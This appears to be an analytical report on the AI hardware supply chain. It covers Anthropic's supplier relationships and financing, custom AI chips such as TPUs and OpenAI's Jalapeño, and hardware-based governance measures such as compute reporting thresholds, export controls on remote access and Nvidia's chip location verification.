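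Anthropic could cover a gap of that size for some years. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the offering at $131 billion, and it expects to keep about $117 billion from the two share sales, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around low growth, near the tenth percentile of what it expects. The commitments therefore make a slowdown expensive for Anthropic but not impossible. But in a passage that Kahn quotes, Anthropic tells investors that to meet these commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

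Anthropic also needs the cloud companies to reach its customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude to their own business customers, and Anthropic pays them a fee. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through these marketplaces, down from 48% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). The 44% amounts to nearly $15 billion. If one cloud company dropped Claude, some of its customers would presumably buy from Anthropic directly, and Anthropic can run its models on several makes of chip. It could survive losing any one of its cloud suppliers, though with serious damage, but probably not all of them at once.

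### What Anthropic is worth to its suppliers

*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares each supplier's contract with the supplier's size by spreading Anthropic's commitment evenly over the life of the contract and dividing the yearly amount by the supplier's revenue.

| Supplier | Yearly commitment as a share of supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale | About 2,300% |
| SpaceX, the owner of SpaceXAI | 63% |
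| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Alphabet, the owner of Google | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

These are not shares of current sales, since much of the capacity does not exist yet. Nscale, which builds data centres, has for example promised Anthropic far more computing than it now sells to all its customers combined. But the differences are so large that the ranking is probably right.

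On trade alone, Anthropic needs the three big cloud companies much more than they need it. Losing Anthropic's business would barely reduce each company's total revenue, though it would hurt its cloud division more. Broadcom, SpaceX, Akamai and Nscale depend heavily on Anthropic. Anthropic also depends on SpaceX, but from early 2027 either company can end their agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI is also a competitor, because it trains its own models.

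Companies don't have to disclose most details of these relationships. Cape Fear Advisors found eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but both sides named each other in their 2026 filings in only four cases. Nvidia's filings for that year don't mention Anthropic. Anthropic's own list of major owners covers only voting shares, so it leaves out Google and Amazon. There is also no figure for how much of TSMC's or Micron's revenue comes from Anthropic, since those companies mostly sell to the firms that supply it. Filings are good evidence about money, voting rights and cancellation rights, but they would not normally record a phone call in which a supplier asked Anthropic to test a model for longer or release it sooner.

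### Circular financing

Financing is circular when a supplier puts money into a customer that spends it on the supplier's products. Broadcom is the clearest case, since it leases equipment to Anthropic, offers Anthropic loans to help pay the rent, and now owns some of its shares. Amazon's notes work in a similar way. Zinner explains that when they fall due, Amazon can recover any remaining debt by paying Anthropic less under their other agreements.

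Such arrangements can make demand for chips look stronger than ordinary customers' spending would justify, though this worry is easy to exaggerate in Anthropic's case. The seven suppliers provided about 22% of the money Anthropic raised in November, and their $26 billion is less than 3% of its obligations. Anthropic will have to get nearly all the rest of the money for those obligations from paying Claude customers or from other investors and lenders.

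Circular financing also concentrates losses. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would at once lose a tenant, any money it had lent and the value of its shares in Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI: TSMC, the Other AI Central Bank, Steps In*, says Nvidia has become the lender of last resort for companies that buy its chips, so a slump in AI would hurt it as both a seller and a financier.

The conditions suppliers attach to their money are better evidence of what they want than the amounts. Google agreed in March to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic asked for it, of which $10 billion remains available after the share purchase. Access to the money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can delay some of it if revenue falls short. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.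 Both offers reward growth, and neither condition, as Zinner describes it, concerns safety.

### OpenAI and Mistral

OpenAI's deals with chip designers reward growth even more directly. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages, as it buys and installs up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises.

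Nvidia signed a letter of intent with OpenAI in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion, also in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The letter was not binding, and in February 2026 Nvidia put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round instead. Microsoft, a longtime partner of OpenAI, now owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

*TSMC plans investments in Anthropic, OpenAI* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC approved up to $500 million for OpenAI on the same day as its investment in Anthropic. Parekh quotes an interview in which the TSMC executive Kevin Zhang explained the two purchases as part of a "reinforcing loop" that would build a bigger and healthier ecosystem. The purchases are small for TSMC, which approved $40.9 billion of capital spending at the same meeting. Newtalk's *台積電壓線入股Anthropic和OpenAI* (2026) suggests that TSMC also wants to understand demand among the final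 users of its chips. That would be a sensible reason to own a small stake in each developer, since TSMC plans factories years ahead and needs to know how many chips people will want.

ASML's stake in the French developer Mistral gives it more say. The stake is about 11%, far larger than most of those that suppliers bought in Anthropic's placement. ASML's finance chief also received a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which gives ASML an advisory role in decisions about strategy and technology. ASML can't use that role to block the release of a model, but it can ask about a release beforehand. It has given no public sign of doing so. ASML is also an unusual investor because it sells nothing directly to Mistral, so it wouldn't risk losing orders by asking awkward questions.

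### Do Anthropic and its suppliers share a fate?

A host and its microbes have aligned interests when they reproduce together. Owning shares is the closest equivalent for firms, but most of these suppliers' stakes in Anthropic are much too small to have the same effect. If Broadcom charged Anthropic an extra $100 and Anthropic's value fell by the same amount, Broadcom would lose about 9 cents on the shares it bought. In the same situation, Google would lose about $13 and Amazon between $14 and $15. By comparison, ASML's stake in Zeiss SMT means that it loses about €25 for every €100 it gains at Zeiss SMT's expense.

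Google has conflicting interests as an investor in Anthropic because its Gemini models compete with Claude. If a customer leaves Claude for Gemini, Google loses a little as a shareholder and cloud provider but gains all the profit on the new business. A scandal that damaged only Anthropic might leave Google better off, depending on how many customers moved to Gemini and how much value its $147 billion holding lost. Biological partners with complementary functions don't usually have this conflict of interest, since a bacterium such as *Buchnera* can't take over the role of the aphid it lives in.

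TSMC has no such rivalry with Anthropic, but its success doesn't depend on Anthropic's in particular. If OpenAI took Anthropic's customers, OpenAI would need more chips, and TSMC would probably make many of them. Its two investments would also partly offset each other. TSMC's fortunes depend on the AI industry as a whole, and the same is largely true of Nvidia and Micron.

Broadcom's lease to Anthropic suggests that a large contract can tie two firms together more closely than a small shareholding. Broadcom depends more on Anthropic's success than any other buyer in the placement does, except perhaps Google, mainly because of the lease. Anthropic pays it an average of $25 billion a year in rent, so the $1 billion of shares it bought matter little by comparison.

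### A reason for caution or a reason for speed

Owning part of an AI developer could make a supplier care more about safety. If a disaster destroyed Anthropic, Google and Amazon would together lose stakes worth more than $400 billion at the offering price, in addition to any sales. This gives them a financial reason to want careful testing, which ordinary suppliers lack. Lenders and landlords should also prefer caution, because they gain little if a gamble succeeds and could lose a lot if it fails. For example, the rent Broadcom receives under the existing lease stays the same if Anthropic grows ten times larger, but may stop if Anthropic collapses.

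The minimum payments could also make the cloud companies less worried about a slowdown. As long as Anthropic can pay, Google and Amazon receive their minimums whether the computers are training a new model or standing idle. The pressure to keep growing falls on Anthropic, which has to make the payments.

But suppliers also want new orders, and shares give them a further reason to want growth. An invented example shows how the two interests compare. Suppose a safety measure delays a new model, so that Anthropic orders $1 billion less from a supplier, and half of that would have been profit. The supplier loses $500 million. To make this up through its shares alone, it would need the measure to raise Anthropic's value by the following amounts:

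| Supplier's stake | Necessary rise in Anthropic's value | As a share of Anthropic's value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9%, as Nvidia bought | About $55 billion | 5% |
| 13%, as Google owns | Under $4 billion | 0.3% |

If the only benefit to Anthropic were a smaller chance of a disaster that wiped out its value, the measure would have to reduce that chance by 5 percentage points to pay off for a supplier with a 0.9% stake, but by only a third of a point for one with a 13% stake. (The supplier would also lose its future sales to Anthropic in such a disaster, but that is true whether or not it owns shares.) Few safety measures reduce the risk of such a disaster by 5 points, so owning shares does little to make Nvidia, AMD, Micron or TSMC more cautious. It could make Google and Amazon significantly more cautious.

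The evidence suggests that even Google and Amazon are motivated more by growth than by safety. They made lending Anthropic more money conditional on revenue and computing capacity. They may also have discussed safety privately, and they may trust Anthropic to look after it and so reasonably think a safety condition unnecessary, since the founders started the company partly for that purpose. But the published terms don't make Anthropic safer, and they give it another reason to hurry.

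The suppliers are also unlikely to help Anthropic slow down alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that Anthropic would accept most of its own proposals for slowing AI development only if the whole industry did the same, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. A supplier with money in several developers would lose a lot of orders if they all slowed down, but little if only one did and the others took its customers.

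An accident at OpenAI that led governments to ban advanced models would hurt Anthropic, but OpenAI has no financial reason to take Anthropic's losses into account. Nvidia and Microsoft do, because they own shares in both companies and would bear part of the loss at each. They therefore have some reason to support precautions across the industry, especially those that don't reduce orders for chips. Testing models more thoroughly before release might be one such precaution, since it takes a good deal of computing power.

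## Cloud companies and AI developers that design their own chips

Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy huge numbers of chips from Nvidia, but they also design their own. OpenAI presented its first chip in June 2026, and Anthropic confirmed in August that it was hiring a design team. These companies are taking on some of the specialised work for which they needed Nvidia. However, none of them has a factory that can make advanced chips, so they still depend on the companies that do.

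### Google's TPUs

Google has had its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), since 2015. It also runs a cloud and trains the Gemini models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Google owned more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than any other company, mainly because of its TPUs. *Our eighth generation TPUs* (Vahdat, April 2026) announced Google's latest generation, which has one chip for training models and another for inference (running finished models for users).

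Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC makes both chips and that the Taiwanese company MediaTek now helps with the design. Broadcom had been Google's only design partner since 2015, so a second partner makes it harder for Broadcom to exploit Google's dependence on it. Google has no comparable alternative to TSMC. TSMC could not package enough chips in 2026, and according to 台灣產經新聞網's *Google 開始銷售 TPU 晶片，正式跨足半導體供應商行列* (2026), analysts cut their estimate of that year's TPU output from about 4 million to about 3 million. Memory is also scarce. Business Insider's *Google Deepmind CEO says the memory shortage* quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, as saying that key components remain in short supply even though Google has its own chips.

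Google now also supplies chips to other companies. It began delivering TPU systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. Meta now runs TPUs in its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Oracle plans to offer them in its cloud from 2027, though EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026) gives no prices or quantities. TPUs, which reduced Google's dependence on Nvidia, have therefore made other companies depend on Google, including Meta and Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini.

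These sales have caused conflict inside Google, where researchers and the cloud division compete for the same chips. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* reports that Google's own researchers were queueing for what was left. In July 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that Google allocates computing power first to frontier AI research, then to products such as Search and YouTube, and then to cloud customers. But Google presumably can't take back capacity it has already promised to a customer.

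Having its own chips has not given Google DeepMind a clear lead in computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives central estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, which rents nearly all its computers, and 1.58 million for DeepMind, with ranges that overlap a lot. One H100-equivalent matches the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Google owns far more computing power than DeepMind uses, but slightly more than half of it goes to Google's other products and cloud customers.

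### Amazon, Microsoft and the AI developers

Amazon's main AI chip is Trainium. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops the chip with help from two outside design firms, Marvell and Alchip. Amazon probably received more than 2 million of the second version in 2024 and 2025. It still uses Nvidia chips too, and Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* lists Amazon's Nova Pro model as trained on both Trainium and Nvidia chips.

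Microsoft's experience shows that money and a guaranteed customer are not enough to make a chip programme succeed. The company introduced its second AI chip, Maia 200, in January 2026, and TSMC makes it on an advanced process, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. But Microsoft produces far fewer chips than Google or Amazon, and Ma and Liu's *Microsoft’s AI Chip Effort Falls Behind* describes a programme that has struggled despite years of work.

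Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI considered building its own foundries, but gave up the idea because of the cost and time and chose to design chips instead. At the time, it had about 20 chip engineers, some of whom had worked on Google's TPUs. Anthropic started later. It says that chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD will remain central (The Next Web, *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*). The same article mentions reported talks with Samsung about manufacturing, and puts the cost of designing an AI chip at roughly $500 million.

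Nvidia is still by far the largest supplier of AI chips. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the rest.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño, from design to data centre

OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, for inference only (OpenAI, 2026). The table compares the companies behind it with those behind a typical Nvidia chip.

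| Stage | Nvidia chip | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how the chip should work | Nvidia | OpenAI |
| Turning the design into a layout for the factory | Nvidia | Broadcom |
| Making the processor | TSMC | Not announced, probably TSMC |
| Making the fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | Not announced, presumably one of the same three |
| Packaging processor and memory together | TSMC | Not announced, probably TSMC |
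| Networking between chips | Mostly Nvidia | Broadcom |
| Boards and racks | Manufacturers such as Wistron | Celestica |
| Data centre | Cloud companies | Microsoft and other partners |
| Software for running models | Nvidia and the developer | OpenAI |

OpenAI's engineers designed the Jalapeño chip around how its models use a chip. During inference, a processor often sits idle while it waits for data from memory, so they designed Jalapeño to move less data. Broadcom helped turn the design into a layout that a factory could use. OpenAI says that going from the first design to the finished layout took nine months, partly because its own AI models helped. The whole effort took longer, since the two companies had already worked together for 18 months by October 2025, according to McKay's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips*.

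TrendForce's *OpenAI Reportedly to Deploy Custom AI Chip on TSMC N3 by End-2026* cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that OpenAI would make a chip code-named Titan at TSMC with Broadcom's help. Titan is probably the same chip as Jalapeño, since the partner and the date match.

Epoch AI estimates that, for a typical AI chip, the foundry makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and packaging begins about 8 weeks before. Packaging can't start without the memory, so if the memory is late, OpenAI could have thousands of processors it can't use, however good their design.

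Celestica then builds the boards and racks, and OpenAI's partners install them. OpenAI planned the first installation for the end of 2026. By June, it had samples running a model in the laboratory but had not finished measuring their performance. Jalapeño was not designed for training, so OpenAI still needs other chips for that.

OpenAI has therefore replaced Nvidia's design work and some of its software, and avoids paying Nvidia a profit on each chip. It now needs Broadcom instead, and probably still needs the factories that make Nvidia's chips.

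### What the design is worth

Nvidia's profit margin gives its customers a good reason to design their own chips. According to Epoch AI's data, one type of TPU, the v6e, cost Google about $4,100 in late 2024, while an Nvidia H100 was priced at $25,000. The TPU had about 93% of the H100's peak speed, so the same peak speed cost Google about $4,400, less than a fifth of Nvidia's price. This comparison overstates Google's saving because the TPU has less memory and the figures leave out what Google spends on its own designers and software. But even a much smaller saving would soon cover the cost of designing a chip. If a chip costs $500 million to design and each one saves the company $10,000 compared with using Nvidia's, the company breaks even after 50,000 chips. Google received about 173,000 v6e chips in the last quarter of 2024.

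The components cost the same kind of money whoever designs the chip. Epoch AI breaks down what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on them in the last quarter of 2025:

| Component | Share of spending |
|---|---|
| Memory | 63% |
| Packaging | 15% |
| Processor | 13% |
| Everything else | 10% |

These four designers used over 90% of both TSMC's advanced packaging and the world's fast memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production. A company that designs its own chip to escape a shortage of Nvidia's may still have to compete with Nvidia for packaging and memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) says that all three memory makers have effectively sold out, and that some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines from ASML. Such payments would resemble those of 2012,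 when chipmakers paid for ASML's research because they needed something they could not make themselves.

### Moving a model to another make of chip

A developer can also reduce its dependence on Nvidia without designing anything, by learning to use other companies' chips. A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, which engineers can copy to any computer. The difficulty is the program that calculates with those numbers. Moving it usually involves five jobs:

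1. *Translate the code.* Engineers write most of a model in a general framework such as PyTorch or JAX. Software specific to each make of chip (CUDA for Nvidia, ROCm for AMD, XLA for TPUs and Neuron for Trainium) turns it into instructions. Code that uses only common operations may run almost at once, but slowly.
2. *Rewrite the kernels.* These are small programs for the calculations that a model repeats most often, tuned to one chip's circuits and memory. AMD's system resembles Nvidia's closely enough for tools to convert much of the code. TPUs and Trainium usually need new kernels.
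3. *Divide the model up again.* A large model runs on many chips at once, and each make has a different amount of memory and different connections.
4. *Check the results.* Chips round numbers in slightly different ways. Over weeks of training, small errors can add up and ruin the model.
5. *Maintain every version.* Whenever researchers change the model's design, engineers have to update the code for each make of chip.

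Inference is easier to move to new chips than training. Each copy of a model uses relatively few chips, so a developer can serve a small share of its users with the new chips and increase that share gradually. A training run may tie up thousands of chips for weeks, and few developers would want to change chips halfway through.

Developers don't publish what this work costs. Parekh found an OpenAI job advertisement for an engineer to lead the work of getting its most advanced models to run well on TPUs, for both training and inference, which suggests a lasting effort rather than a quick conversion. Suppose, for illustration, that the work takes 100 engineers who each cost $1 million a year, or $100 million a year in total. Anthropic owes about $70 billion for computing and other purchases in the year to September 2027, so a 1% price cut would save it about $700 million, seven times the cost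 of the engineers. A start-up that spends $50 million a year on computing could not justify such a team. This may partly explain why Nvidia remains the default in research papers, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), while Anthropic runs Claude on four makes of chip.

### Better terms from Nvidia

A customer's ability to switch limits what a supplier can charge. If a TPU can do a job for $80 and moving the job costs another $5, Nvidia can't charge more than $85 for it. This limit disappears if Google has no TPUs to spare. According to ARPU, Pichai said in 2026 that Google's cloud would have earned more if it could have met demand. A shortage therefore preserves much of Nvidia's power, even over customers whose software would run on other chips.

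OpenAI's dealings with Nvidia and Google show both effects. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia's chips, but in 2025 it began renting Google's TPUs. Parekh recounts that Nvidia reacted quickly and that a new deal with OpenAI followed. OpenAI said it had no current plans to use TPUs. The deal came after the rental, so having an alternative may have helped OpenAI, though the timing doesn't prove it. In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported, from a single source, that OpenAI now intended to buy TPUs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) presents this as a way to add computing power quickly, so the shortage may have mattered more than the price.

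Nvidia can respond by making it more attractive for customers to keep using its chips. In August 2026 it agreed to provide more than $100 billion in credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio that will use only Nvidia's chips. Financing a data centre this way can prevent a developer from switching to other chips, even if its software would run on them.

A company that uses several makes of chip may still rely on some more than others. Parekh links about half of Anthropic's computing commitments to TPUs, though the prospectus doesn't give the TPU share of Anthropic's Google cloud contract. TSMC makes the main AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so switching from Nvidia to Google wouldn't make Anthropic less dependent on TSMC. Anthropic has reportedly discussed having its own chip made by Samsung, which would reduce that dependence.

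### Which abilities a firm can get back

AI developers can gain chip-design skills by hiring engineers from other companies. OpenAI hired some of Google's chip engineers, and Anthropic later hired Clive Chan, who had helped build OpenAI's chip programme. A firm can also pay Broadcom for the parts of the work that it can't do. By contrast, *Buchnera*, the bacterium inside aphids, can't recover the hundreds of genes it has lost. Free-living bacteria sometimes pick up genes from one another, but *Buchnera* has little opportunity to do so because it is shut inside its host's cells.

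The difference between firms and bacteria is much smaller further up the supply chain. The times and costs below are rough guesses for a rich company starting from nothing.

| Ability | What it would take | Resemblance to lost genes |
|---|---|---|
| Running models on another make of chip | A specialist team and some months | Very little |
| Designing an AI chip | About $500 million and one to three years, with a partner | Little |
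| Running data centres | Tens of billions of dollars and several years, partly to get electricity | Some |
| Making memory or packaging chips | Tens of billions and perhaps five to ten years | Considerable |
| Making advanced processors | More than $100 billion and perhaps ten years or more | Strong |
| Building EUV lithography machines | Perhaps 10 to 20 years, and thousands of suppliers | Strongest |

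A company can learn to design chips by hiring, because a few hundred people can bring most of the necessary knowledge with them. Hiring works less well for manufacturing, because a foundry's knowledge is spread across tens of thousands of employees, their machines and years of correcting faults. In line with this difference, OpenAI decided in 2024 to design chips but not make them.

An AI developer that designs its own chips is gaining a new ability rather than recovering one it lost. OpenAI never made chips, just as aphids could not make their own amino acids before *Buchnera* arrived. Firms can acquire a new ability when they foresee needing it, which may matter more to the comparison than whether they can reverse a loss.

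### A weaker veto for suppliers

In the earlier worked example, a supplier that could manage without a developer could force the developer to adopt a safety measure only if the developer had no better alternative. Chips designed by cloud companies and AI developers, along with portable software, provide alternatives. If Nvidia refused to supply Anthropic until it tested its models for longer, Anthropic could use more TPUs and Trainium chips. The refusal would work only if Google, Amazon and AMD also refused, and each of them would gain sales by continuing to supply Anthropic.

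A supplier that is easier to replace also has less power to push a developer to be less careful. Whether easier replacement makes the public safer therefore depends on whether the developer or its suppliers care more about safety.

Custom chips also make it easier for suppliers to cut off a single AI developer. TSMC can't easily keep the Nvidia chips it makes away from one developer, because cloud companies buy them and rent them to many customers, but it would know who was going to use a chip designed by OpenAI. Stopping production of that chip would not affect phone production, and while demand exceeds supply, TSMC could sell the capacity to another customer. A threat to stop making the chip would therefore be much more credible than a threat to stop serving Nvidia. But carrying it out would do less, because OpenAI could still use Nvidia's chips. TSMC could make a careless developer's computing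 more expensive, but it probably could not stop the developer's work.

### One company deciding for several layers

Google can make some safety decisions without asking a supplier or a customer. It could require every large Gemini training run to pass a test before it received any TPUs, and its engineers could build the check into the chips, the cloud software and the training program together. Anthropic would have to negotiate most of this with Google, Amazon and others. Marciniak (2026) notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that combining layers of the supply chain can reduce the costs of dealing with other firms, and those costs include negotiating agreements on safety.

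A pause in training would also waste less of Google's money than of Anthropic's. Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments to the cloud companies, whereas Google could rent its TPUs to waiting customers, including its rivals. DeepMind's estimated computing power in December 2025 was larger than Anthropic's total of 1.19 million H100-equivalents, so if Google had stopped its own AI work and rented all of that capacity to Anthropic, Anthropic's computing power would have more than doubled. To slow the whole field, Google would have to give up the rent and either leave the chips idle or use them for something else, such as safety research.

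Google's known choices favour speed. Pichai's first priority in allocating TPUs is to keep Google competitive in frontier AI, and he does not list safety as a separate priority. This is only weak evidence that Google neglects safety, because DeepMind does safety research and may get computing power for it under the first priority. It is better evidence that a company operating at several layers of the supply chain will use its freedom for whatever its leaders want most.

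The same freedom also makes it easier to carry out a bad decision. When a developer rents from an independent cloud company, somebody outside the developer can at least object to what it is doing. Marciniak warns that control over several layers can become a form of private government, which is most dangerous when the service is important and hard to replace, the decisions are opaque, and the people affected cannot effectively challenge them. Google's internal arrangements are harder to examine than Anthropic's contracts. If DeepMind agreed with Google's cloud division to test a model for longer in exchange for more TPUs, and the two later dropped the condition, there would be no contract in which investors could see the change.

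## Safety checks that chip makers and cloud providers could apply

A company that trains a very large AI model needs tens of thousands of chips for months, and most developers get them from other companies. Before supplying them, a chip designer or cloud company could ask who the customer is, where the chips will be, and how the customer tests its models. By December 2026 suppliers had begun to check identities and locations, largely because the US government wanted them to. None seems to have published a contract that makes supply depend on safety testing.

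### Why hardware is easier to control than software

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Anybody who has a dataset or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object that somebody has to make and deliver. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, build the best-known case for governing AI through hardware on this difference, though they credit earlier work from 2018 with pointing out its importance. They list four useful properties of computing power:

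- *It is detectable.* Training a large model can take thousands of chips in a big data centre that uses a lot of electricity.
- *It is excludable.* A supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, or switch off one that it rents out.
- *It is quantifiable.* Anyone who knows how many chips a customer has, how fast they are and how long they run can work out the most computing the customer could have done.
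- *Few firms make it.* A rule that binds a handful of companies reaches almost every developer.

A government could use these properties to find out who is training large models, influence who gets chips, and enforce its rules. Sastry and colleagues discuss twelve ways to do this, from an international register of chips to a system that would require several parties to approve a risky training run. They disagree with one another about which of these would be desirable. They also count managers at AI companies as policymakers, so on their account a supplier could adopt some of these checks without waiting for a law.

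Computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. If the computing needed for a dangerous ability halves every year, a threshold that just catches it today will miss it next year. Sastry and colleagues add that some specialised models, such as military ones, could be dangerous without needing many chips.

### Cloud companies that know their customers

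Cloud companies already know a good deal about their largest customers, because they bill them for the time they use. A reporting system could build on this in four steps:

1. Before renting out a large cluster, the cloud company finds out who owns the customer and who will use the computers.
2. It multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time to get an upper limit on the customer's computing.
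3. If the total passes a threshold, it tells a regulator.
4. The regulator asks the customer what it is training and how it has tested it.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, the figure in an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. An Nvidia H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision developers often use for training. If it averages 40% of that speed, a 100-day run would need about 29,000 H100s, and a cloud company could hardly overlook a customer using that many.

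A cloud company could count chips and measure electricity use and the traffic between machines without reading the customer's code or data. This traffic is usually much heavier when thousands of chips train one model than when small groups of chips answer users' questions. But the company could not learn from these measurements whether the finished model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack, or whether the developer had checked for this.

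A customer could also avoid the threshold by splitting its work among several clouds, unless a regulator added up the reports. A developer with its own data centres, such as Google, has no outside cloud company to report it.

Checking customers' identities costs little compared with a contract worth billions of dollars. A cloud company might lose more if customers who disliked the checks moved to a competitor that didn't require them, so a careful provider has a reason to want the same rule for all providers.

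The United States came close to such a rule in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training certain powerful models. President Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, before the department finalized the proposal. In the European Union, developers, not their cloud companies, must notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 operations.

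American export law left a large gap for cloud computing. In 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decided that renting out computing power was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one located in, say, Malaysia and use it over the internet.

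BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to stop companies from getting around export restrictions in this way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres linked together to share work can count as one. Those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

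BIS sets the limit at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, less than 3% of the number in the example above. The rule therefore covers fairly small customers, but only from certain countries. An American developer could rent a hundred times as many chips without anyone asking whether it had tested its models.

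The rule depends on what the supplier knows. Under American export law, deliberately ignoring warning signs counts as knowledge, so a supplier has good reason to investigate its customers rather than avoid asking questions.

### Chips that report where they are

A chip in Shenzhen cannot easily pretend to be in Kuala Lumpur, because its signals take time to travel. To check its location, a server in a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, which proves which chip is replying, and the server times the reply. The furthest away the chip can be is

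distance = signal speed × time for the round trip / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a request and gets a reply 4 milliseconds later, the chip is within about 400 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner.

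Nvidia's tool for checking where its chips are, called Fleet Intelligence, combines signal delays with data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring warehouses it is in.

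Smugglers can still disconnect a chip. The supplier would then know that something was wrong but not where the chip was, so the check would mainly help the supplier decide whether to keep selling to that customer. Someone in a forbidden country can also remotely use a chip that is exactly where it should be. Location checks therefore work much better alongside customer checks, and neither reveals what a model can do.

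Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes the software as a free service that supports Nvidia's three latest generations of data-centre chips and also monitors whether they are working properly. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a small number given that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025.

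Nvidia first offered location checks as an optional software update, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that this might limit its use against smugglers, who presumably would not install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no starting date. It will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

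### How Nvidia came to support the controls

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued under the Biden administration in January 2025, set up a worldwide licensing system and added an entry about cloud services to the warning signs that exporters should look for. Nvidia objected to the rule that month and praised the government for having "wisely refrained from dictating the design, marketing and sale" of ordinary computers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

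In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, also raised a technical objection, arguing that hidden access or a remote "kill switch" in a chip would give hackers a way in. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* that when Nvidia presented its location software, it said the software contained no kill switch.

This objection is much stronger against a switch that can disable a chip than against a message that reports its location. Anyone who stole the means of disabling chips could shut down data centres around the world. A location check can leak information, but it needn't let anybody control the chip.

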